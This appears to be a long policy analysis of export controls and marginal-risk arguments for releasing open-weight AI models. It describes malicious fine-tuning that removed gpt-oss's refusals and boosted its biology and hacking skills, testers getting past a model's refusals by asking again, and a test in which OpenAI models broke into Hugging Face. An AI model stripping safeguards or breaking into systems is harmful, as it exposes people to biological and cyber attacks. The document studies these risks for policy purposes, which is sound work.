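In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of their weights when they publish them, but that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

The computers that run the model are an obvious candidate for control. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips. At 16 bits each, they would fill about 40. Few individuals own that much equipment, but it is far below the threshold in the November 2026 rule, which requires a license for rented computing equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Chip controls can therefore limit how many copies of a published model a Chinese company runs at once, but they can hardly stop the company from running one.

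The 2025 rule would also have required a license to export a private model built by extensive further training of published weights. This would have covered an American company's improved version, but a foreign developer with enough chips could do the same training at home. American jurisdiction would then depend on where the chips came from.

Officials have the most control before publication, when only the developer has the weights. But requiring a license at that stage would restrict publishing and raise the main legal objection to controlling weights.

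### Whether weights are speech

Under the First Amendment, the government can rarely require permission before someone publishes. If weights are speech, requiring a license to post them is a prior restraint, the kind of restriction American courts distrust most. *The Open Weight Paradox* treats the matter as nearly settled, arguing that courts have consistently protected computer code and would apply their strictest standard to a ban on publishing it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

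The encryption cases support Vagle's caution. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to post encryption code, and held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but Commerce relaxed the rules before the court decided. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court called for intermediate rather than strict scrutiny, and said judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in regulating it.

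The reasoning in these cases applies less well to weights than to source code, which programmers write and other programmers read to learn how it works. A computer produces weights during training, and hardly anyone can learn an idea by reading trillions of numbers. But researchers do study published weights to find out how models work, and publishing them may be the only way to let others check a scientific claim about a model, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

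If weights do count as speech, the procedure for licensing them would matter as much as the threshold. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to block a film, to go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required a license "until further notice." A similar letter forbidding a developer to publish its weights would be hard to defend under *Freedman*.

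## How developers use "already available" to justify a release

No license requirement applies to publishing model weights, so each developer decides for itself whether to release them. Developers often defend a release by arguing that people can already get something about as capable. This argument is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing technology makes possible.

The idea became prominent in the 2024 debate over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that researchers disagreed about the dangers partly because they examined different parts of the problem and made different assumptions. An open model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, for example, but so can the internet. They asked analysts to work through six steps:

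- name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources;
- describe the risk that exists without open models;
- describe the existing defenses;
- give evidence of what open models add;
- ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition;
- state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Six of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had not completed these steps. When they applied the method themselves, they found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools and defenders could use the same models. This finding assumed that defenders would keep having better tools than attackers. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open models let non-experts make images of a specific person and users can easily get around the safeguards. Some of the 25 authors worked for organizations that publish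 or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face, but the method did not simply favor release.

The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the same approach that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that President Biden had ordered. In the *Background* chapter, the agency counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from less capable models and from other technologies, such as search engines. It also had to come from future releases, beyond the risk from models whose weights were already public.

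The agency wanted to avoid rules that treated open models more strictly than equally risky alternatives. It added that this did "not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe systems exist. Developers have since used marginal risk for a different purpose, to decide whether to publish a particular model. A model that is no riskier than its competitors gives the government no reason to single it out, but it can still be dangerous.

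NTIA also noticed that researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so the evidence that would justify a restriction may come too late. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the agency nevertheless advised against restricting open weights for the time being and proposed continuous monitoring instead.

### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI made the most detailed public case of this kind in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Under OpenAI's own safety policy, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating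 a known biological threat.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests, which shows little about a model that an attacker can retrain. The OpenAI researchers therefore took the role of an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

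OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles using a command line. They called the whole procedure malicious fine-tuning, where fine-tuning means further training of a finished model.

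For biology, they compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had rated o3 below High.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
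| Long answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting protocols not found online | Better than all three, by more than chance |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, averaged | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge but did worse on the other internal tests. On SecureBio's tests, the two scored about the same. The fine-tuned model fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols. On most tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well as the released version of gpt-oss without a browser.

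The hacking version did slightly better than the original on professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it scored below o3. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most of the failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical against a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer, but on a live system they would probably reveal the attacker.

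OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. They also wrote that their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

The evidence that gpt-oss was below High was stronger than the evidence that it added little to what existing open models could do. In hacking, the study compared gpt-oss only with o3, so it showed that gpt-oss was weak, but not that anyone else had already published an equally good model. In biology, the margin of error on some tests was several points, about the same as the gap with DeepSeek R1. The researchers also did not fine-tune the other open models, so those models' worst-case abilities were higher than their scores suggest. This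 makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was, so the error is on the cautious side.

Other limitations may instead have led the study to underestimate what an attacker could get out of the model. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and the researchers did not restore the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The study also had no outside judge of the decision to release the model. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the news site Transformer objected that OpenAI's approach was based on "a moving target" and tied to internal frameworks. It also reported that hundreds of versions with the refusals removed had appeared since the release.

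### Inkling and other releases in 2026

Thinking Machines, an AI company, made a similar argument in 2026 to defend releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports internal tests, outside tests by four organizations, and a fine-tuning study in which the company trained both models to comply with harmful requests. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk because "models of comparable or greater strength in these domains are already downloadable."

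The company called such a finding "important but not sufficient." It also asked whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, since the model handles images and audio and users can easily customize it. This is better than comparing scores alone. But the post gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how close "comparable" was. It also doesn't specify a capability level that would have blocked the release regardless of what other developers had done. Thinking Machines acknowledged that the balance would change as its models approached the frontier, and promised to publish conditions for stopping a release.

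Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation standards they proposed, and most met none. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. A developer that says "already available" without making such comparisons is guessing.

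### Clauses about rival developers

Several companies with closed models use the same reasoning in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. They apply it to their safeguards in general as well as to any publication of weights.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers cases where another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system (Critical is the level above High) without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers decisions to go ahead with a model when industry-wide risk is high. Microsoft's clause, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, concerns how the company rates a model's risk.

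| Company | Operative words | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | Rigorous confirmation of the rival's action, a finding that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and information showing that OpenAI remains the more protective |
| Anthropic | its own risks are "relatively lower" given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems" | A comparison with competitors' models and safeguards, and an account of how it affected the decision |
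| Microsoft | the assessment "considers the marginal capability uplift" over "currently available tools and information" | None stated in the clause |

OpenAI's conditions are the most specific. The company must also announce the adjustment publicly. However, its promise to remain more protective than the rival means little if the rival has published its weights, because users can strip the safeguards from those, and almost any safeguard would then be more protective. The Safety Advisory Group also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether the safeguards on an ordinary release are sufficient. None of the conditions in the rival clause apply to that judgment, so a competitor's release could influence OpenAI's decision without any announcement.

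OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarized the clause as "we may adjust our requirements," a line that drew criticism, Fortune (2025) reported. The clause may not last, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when *Path to Astra* rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity.

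Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. If an argument about marginal risk (how much a model adds to the risk from other developers' models) plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the report needs approval only from the chief executive and one other officer. The report must describe the benefits of going ahead and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The company must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small.

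Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing protections against helping people make known chemical and biological weapons. It also promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Unlike OpenAI, it does not promise to remain more protective than a careless rival.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the change was smaller than it looked because earlier versions had also warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not match them. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments a company would not follow. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

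Microsoft's clause can relax the company's requirements, although it does not mention doing so. If a less careful company publishes a dangerous model, the uplift from Microsoft's next model shrinks, even though that model has not changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticized the clause for making the company's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

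In all three cases, the company that wants to go ahead also judges the evidence, whereas under the statutory test of foreign availability an exporter had to convince the Secretary of Commerce.

### Compared with what, and available to whom

The choice of baseline can determine how much a release appears to add. Fine-tuned gpt-oss added almost nothing beyond o3 and a little beyond the best open models, but it would presumably have added a lot beyond a search engine. Each comparison is legitimate for some purpose, which is why Kapoor and colleagues asked analysts to state their baseline.

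A closed model is an awkward baseline for an open one. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from the public version by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. A real attacker would probably get less. If o3 scores 60 without refusals but attackers can get only 40 from the public version, an open model that scores 55 is below the baseline yet gives attackers 15 points more than they had. The unrestricted o3 is a sensible measure of whether gpt-oss is dangerous in absolute terms, but not of what is already available.

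The developer of a closed model can also monitor how people use it and block those who misuse it, but nobody can do this once someone is running downloaded weights on a private computer. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are therefore safe, because their safeguards also fail. A release of weights has to be compared with what a particular attacker can actually obtain from the closed model, which is harder to determine than a test score.

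Once a model's weights are public, the skill needed to modify it is less of a barrier than it seems, because one person with some expertise can remove the model's refusals and share the result with everyone. Biological fine-tuning is harder, and the OpenAI researchers thought a novice would lack the expertise to assemble some of their training data. But a skilled group could also share its fine-tuned version.

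Two models with the same score can differ in how much they cost to run. At 4 bits per weight, gpt-oss-120b's roughly 120 billion weights take up about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a single Nvidia H200 chip, while Kimi K3 needs about ten. If a developer matched Kimi K3's score with a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, a comparison of scores would show no marginal risk, even though far more people could afford to run the new model. Wallace and colleagues listed ease of use among the factors their comparison left out.

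### How comparable releases add up

Even with a sensible baseline, the comparison has a flaw when developers repeat it. Suppose the best open model scores 100 on a test of some dangerous ability. A developer has a new model that scores 5 percent higher. The test is noisy, so the developer calls the two models comparable and publishes. The next developer compares its model with that one, also finds a difference of 5 percent, and publishes too. After n releases, the best open model scores:

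100 × 1.05ⁿ

That is about 128 after five releases and 163 after ten. Every developer has truthfully reported a small increase, but open models are about 63 percent above where they started. If one developer had proposed going from 100 to 163 in a single step, nobody would have called the two models comparable.

A model that scores 63 percent higher is not necessarily 63 percent more dangerous, because the harm may depend on whether it passes a particular level, such as the point at which a novice can complete a task that used to need an expert. If that level is 150, the eighth release stays just below it, at 148, and the ninth crosses it, at 155, even though the ninth developer raised the score by the same percentage as all the others.

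Wallace and colleagues saw this danger in their own method and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could push open models to High or Critical levels without any single release causing a clear jump. Their model then became part of the baseline for later releases.

AI models have already improved a lot at hacking. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. A year later, Kimi K3 completed the simulated network in the British and American assessment once. The networks were different, so the two results do not show how much models improved. But a developer whose model is as good as Kimi K3 can now call that model comparable to what is already available, a claim the developer could not have made in 2025.

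The baseline also moves when developers compare open models with closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes standardized evaluation for open models that match the most capable closed models, and lighter measures for those well below that level. As closed models improve, an open model that needed standardized evaluation one year could qualify for the lighter measures the next.

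One remedy is to keep the starting baseline fixed. If every developer in the example had compared its model with the original 100 and allowed an increase of up to 20 percent, the fourth release, at 122, would have exceeded the limit. Anthropic does something similar for one of its thresholds. It asks whether a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical and biological weapons, and gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of its baseline. A fixed baseline works less well if other developers have ignored the rule. Once a model that scores 155 is public, refusing to release one that scores 163 prevents only the increase from 155 to 163. The comparison with 100 is still a good measure of how much risk has built up, but it is a poor guide to the effect of one more release.

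An absolute ceiling does not depend on any earlier model. A ceiling of 150 would block the ninth release even if the eighth was almost as good. OpenAI's High level served as a ceiling for gpt-oss, which is the main reason the decision to publish was easier to defend than it would have been with a comparison alone. However, a ceiling is only as reliable as the tests, and a developer that cannot draw out a model's full ability may publish a model that exceeds the ceiling. A ceiling also fails if a single developer publishes a model above it, since everyone can then download the capability and a clause like OpenAI's lets other developers follow. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

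Some developers reply that if only one of them refuses to release a model, it changes nothing or makes things worse. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is strongest when equivalent weights are already online, because nobody can recall them, and weaker when a rival is only likely to release something. The risk from other companies is "unavoidable" only if they would do the same thing whatever Anthropic did, and GovAI's worry was that they would follow its example. If ten developers each go ahead because the other nine will, the group could avoid the risk even though each developer can call it unavoidable.

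Holding back a model can also be useful when a rival catches up, because if the rival publishes an equivalent model six months later, defenders have had six months to prepare. Thinking Machines gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organizations early access so they could strengthen their defenses before the public got the model. Such a delay is probably more useful in cybersecurity than in biology, because a software company can often repair a flaw within weeks, while developing a new vaccine or a better system for detecting outbreaks usually takes much longer.

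## Where the computer precedent fits model weights and where it fails

Researchers comparing AI controls with the older computer controls have reached different conclusions. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that AI poses many of the same challenges as high-performance computers and encryption, which the United States has controlled, because an AI system consists of familiar hardware and software, and only what it learns from its training data is new. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished hardware from models. Chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, so a government can count them and keep them from a buyer. Trained models are "easily shareable, non-rivalrous intangible goods", so one person can have a copy without leaving less for anyone else.

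Sastry and colleagues' distinction is the more useful one here, but it applies fully only after the weights have left their developer. If nobody steals its weights, a company that keeps them on its own machines can withhold them about as well as the only maker of a room-sized computer could withhold its product. Weights become uncontrollable in the time it takes to upload them, whereas computers became so over several years, as prices fell and dealers multiplied.

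### Bounds for a model

The Stanford researchers looked for a threshold between the best computer a hostile buyer could already get and the least powerful one that some important military application required. For models, the lower bound is the ability of the best open-weight model, or any better model the attacker already has. The upper bound is the least ability needed for a harmful task that those models can't yet do.

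The lower bound depends on the attacker. A Chinese army unit may be able to use a closed Chinese model, while criminals have open models and whatever they can get from a hosted model despite its safeguards. Publishing the weights of a better model raises the bound for both at the same time.

In 1995 the researchers could predict the lower bound because, by their rule of thumb, a computer became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped. Published weights have no such delay. The nearest substitute for predicting the lower bound is the lag between closed and open models. If open models usually reach a given level six months after closed ones, the lower bound in six months will be roughly the level of today's best closed models.

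Evidence for the upper bound is better for models than for computers in one respect. The Stanford researchers had to ask engineers what the smallest adequate computer would be and then look up its rating, whereas testers can give a model the harmful task itself or a simulation of it. But the simulations tend to be easier than the real task. The networks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an attack on a well-defended company may require more ability than the tests require.

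### How far open models trail closed ones

Several groups have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. Its *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later findings. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind. The British figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking.

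| Measurement | Lag of open models, in months |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall index, October 2025 | about 3 |
| Epoch AI, overall index, May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro overall, May 2026 | about 8 |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The table doesn't show clearly whether the gap is closing. AISI thought the gap was closing, at least in hacking, because open models had been 6 to 10 months behind in its internal tests through most of 2025. The overall lag measured by Epoch AI grew slightly over a similar period. Differences of a month or two are probably too small to interpret, since the groups used different tests and models.

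The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, used 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points. It put the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, or on similar ones, which raises their models' scores more than their underlying ability. A developer that compares its model with others on public tests may therefore be comparing preparation as much as ability.

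The scores also have wide margins of error. In Epoch AI's data, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The closed GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, with an interval from 155.8 to 167.5. Each interval is wider than the 8-point gap between open and closed models. The intervals also overlap, though this doesn't show that the two models are equal.

A lag in months is also easy to misread. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated it this way:

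lag = D − T

D is the open model's release date, and T is the date when a closed model first reached the same score. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used there, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is the time between closed and open models reaching 51, so it does not imply that open models will reach 60 in another 3.4 months. If closed models improve faster, the same lag will cover a larger difference in ability. AISI similarly warned that its own figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

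Averages also hide differences between abilities. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which is programming what a user sees on a screen. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly worse at hacking than the best closed models. It scored 32 percent on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A developer could have wrongly used the coding result to call a new hacking model "comparable" to Kimi K3, or the hacking result to call Kimi K3 harmless.

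The lower bound in the Stanford method therefore has to come from tests of the particular ability that the harmful task needs, rather than from the overall lag. The figures for hacking are reasonably good, but the table has none for biology.

### A comparable model that crosses the line

Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of some dangerous ability, a harmful task becomes possible at 62, and a developer wants to publish a model that scores 63. A valid threshold lies between the lower bound of 60 and the upper bound of 62. The developer can fairly call the new model comparable to the existing one because it scores only 5 percent higher, but publishing it would still give everyone the ability to do the task.

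If the task had required a score of 70, the developer could have published a model scoring 69 without making the task possible, even though nobody would call 69 comparable to 60. The size of the increase matters much less than whether a task's required score falls within it.

Measurement error makes this harder to see. If each model's measured score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference of 3 points has a standard error of about 2.8, and the developer can truthfully report that it is not statistically significant. But if the errors are independent and normally distributed around the measured scores, there is about a 69 percent chance that the new model's true score is at least 62, and about a 16 percent chance that the old model's is. The chance that this release first makes the task possible is therefore 0.69 × 0.84, or about 58 percent. With noisy tests, a developer can fail to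 detect a significant difference even when the new model is more likely than not to make the task possible for the first time.

In 1995 the valid range ran from 4,200 to just under 7,000 Mtops, wide enough for officials to choose a number inside it. In this example the range is 2 points wide, no larger than the standard error, so nobody could apply a valid threshold with confidence even though one exists.

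Once the developer publishes, the lower bound rises to 63. Under the method, the task at 62 then counts as lost, and the search moves to the next requirement above 63.

Requirements are seldom as sharp as 62, either. Kimi K3 completed the simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, and the best closed models in six or seven. If an attacker's chance of success is p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then:

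chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, an attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At 65 percent, three attempts are more than enough. AISI estimated that a full-length run of GLM-5.2 on this network cost about $46, so 22 attempts cost about $1,000. An attacker can therefore make up for a large gap in ability cheaply, which a developer will miss by asking only whether a model can do the task. The 22-attempt figure is rough, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent, and a real company might notice the failed attempts.

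Requirements can also fall quickly. In July, Kimi K3 could not take full control of a program through any of the 41 known flaws in the joint assessment. By late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another open model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working one-click attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The two tests differ, so they don't measure how much open models improved in three months. But by October, a developer relying on the July result would have placed the upper bound too high.

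### Copies, and the chips to run them

Under the legal test of foreign availability, a foreign maker that could spare 15 computers for an army that needed 60 did not supply a sufficient quantity. Published weights can't fail the test this way, because any army can download one file and copy it 60 times. One upload meets the requirements for both quantity and availability without restriction, so the remaining questions are whether the source is foreign and whether the model is as good as the controlled one. The case then depends almost entirely on comparable quality. The Stanford researchers could read a computer's quality off a rating, but quality is what tests of models measure least reliably.

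Model weights still need chips to run. Each running copy of Kimi K3 takes about ten Nvidia H200s, so 60 copies running at once would need about 600. IAPP's *A view from DC* offers this hardware requirement as a practical reason for China's openness. China lacks the computing power to serve the world from its own data centers, so publishing weights leaves the countries that use them to supply their own.

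This reply is persuasive for uses that need many copies of a model running all day, such as reading a whole population's messages. Scarce chips then limit the number of copies, much as a small factory once limited output. The reply is much weaker for a task that needs to be done only once. By AISI's estimate, a full attempt on the simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and a criminal can rent that much computing by the hour. The limit also weakens over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

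### One decision for every buyer

The 1996 computer rule put countries into four tiers, and officials could attach conditions to a license. A developer who posts weights can do neither, and the decision to post them applies equally to Britain and North Korea. Just Security argued that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their customers were, "destroying the core of open access." Developers could make these checks, but a model available only to approved customers is no longer open.

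A developer also cannot take released weights back. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) gave this as one of their main reasons for treating advanced open models with care, and proposed looking for arrangements between fully open and fully closed. AISI noted that the developer can also no longer improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness.

Governments rarely recovered exported computers, so model weights differ less from computers in this respect than they first appear to. Sun's recovery of its machine from China was an exception. But officials could still change the rules for later sales, as Congress did when it required notice of later shipments. The largest computers also needed parts and service, which a downloaded file does not.

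When model weights are released, the full loss comes at once. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, warned that regulators without reliable tests will sometimes judge wrongly, and that "an open model that clears a badly drawn line proliferates globally." A developer can withhold a model now and publish it next year, but it can't take back a model it has published. The Stanford researchers let officials choose either end of the valid range according to how cautious they were. For weights, the fact that release is irreversible favors a threshold well below the upper bound, by at least the tests' margin of error. The drawback is that some harmless models will reach researchers and small companies late.

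### Models that users can upgrade

In 1998, Stanford researchers proposed rating each expandable workstation at the highest performance it could reach. The same approach works for models, and OpenAI's fine-tuning study of gpt-oss was a form of it.

Removing a model's refusals is the easier part of an upgrade, and AISI's testers hardly needed to do it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and when it did, they asked again. Since the safeguards on these open models already stopped so little, further training that adds ability is the more serious concern.

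The analogy with the workstation starts to fail here. A Cray CS6400 held at most 64 processors, so its highest configuration was known on the day it shipped. Nobody knows how far a model can be improved, because that depends on training methods, data and tools that people may invent after the release, and a developer can test only the ones it has. The buyer of a workstation also had to pay for every processor, while one group that improves a published model can post the result for everyone. A model that scores 60 at release might score 63 a year later without a new release from its developer. In the example above, that would make the harmful task possible, even though the developer had correctly said that its model fell short.

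### Availability that comes from the controlled product

A developer who says that an equivalent model is already available usually means that another developer built one. That may be only partly true if the other developer trained its model on a closed model's answers, a method called distillation.

In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used fraudulent accounts to do this to its models on an "industrial scale", according to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials accused it of building on American intellectual property. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* rejected the accusation as an attempt to recast a technical achievement as theft.

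Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. An inspector could open a computer and find the Intel chips, but the best evidence of distillation is in account records, which belong to the company making the accusation. Distillation also has ordinary uses, such as making a smaller and cheaper version of one's own model. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) called for the government to pursue unlawful extraction through targeted rules, without restricting distillation itself.

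If the accusation is true, the result is the same circularity that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency complained of in 1998. An American company hosts a model, a Chinese company distills it and publishes the result, and the American company then cites the Chinese model as a reason to publish its own. An open American model has the same effect when foreign developers retrain it and repost it under another name.

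Washington could cut off a foreign computer maker's supply of American processors, but a distilled model keeps working after its developer loses access to the original. Knowing where a distilled model came from therefore doesn't help control it, but does help forecast when the next one will appear. If distillation shortens the lag from twelve months to six, and the original model's developer expects an equivalent in six months "whatever we do", that forecast assumes the developer will fail to protect its service from distillation.

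The results for Kimi K3 cast doubt on Khlaaf and colleagues' argument that debates about publishing weights are futile because attackers can extract so much from a model's answers. If Moonshot did distill American models, Kimi K3 still didn't acquire their ability to take control of a program. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the uneven results. Closed models refuse most requests to write attacks, so a model trained on their answers plausibly learns a lot about programming and much less about breaking into systems. If so, safeguards on a closed model also limit what its imitators learn, and withholding the weights protects abilities that its answers don't reveal.

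### Whether the open supply will continue

In the computer cases, claims of foreign availability depended on there being many sellers. Commerce counted 70 vendors of AT-class machines outside CoCom in 1989, so if one had closed, a buyer could have gone to another. The best open models in the 2026 measurements came from a handful of Chinese companies, all answerable to one government.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the draft covers 23 AI technologies. The draft could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters (weights), or with certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 is above that size. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying such models abroad but not access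 over the internet. The American rule of 2025 made the same distinction.

Observers disagree about how much will change. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that the draft signaled a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open models. A Straits Times columnist thought, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the supply but was not doing so. Two months before the draft, Webster (2026) had argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. China also has reasons to keep publishing. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes open weights as a hedge against American chip controls.

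Kimi K3 will remain available whatever Beijing decides, because people have already downloaded it, and developers can go on using it as a baseline. If Chinese releases stopped, though, the lower bound would rise only as fast as other developers published new models and users improved existing ones. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, about 11 points below Kimi K2.6. An American company that published a model scoring 155 after such a halt couldn't claim that a Chinese equivalent was about to appear. Anyone can check that a model is already available by downloading it, but a claim that one will soon be available is a forecast about what a few companies and a ministry will do. It deserves about as much trust as the 2001 forecast that ten manufacturers would soon be selling 32-processor servers.

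### Access for defenders

Publishing a model helps defenders directly, whereas selling a computer to a Chinese weapons laboratory helped the people its weapons might threaten only through the seller's research budget. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) makes a related case for keeping a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools spread widely.

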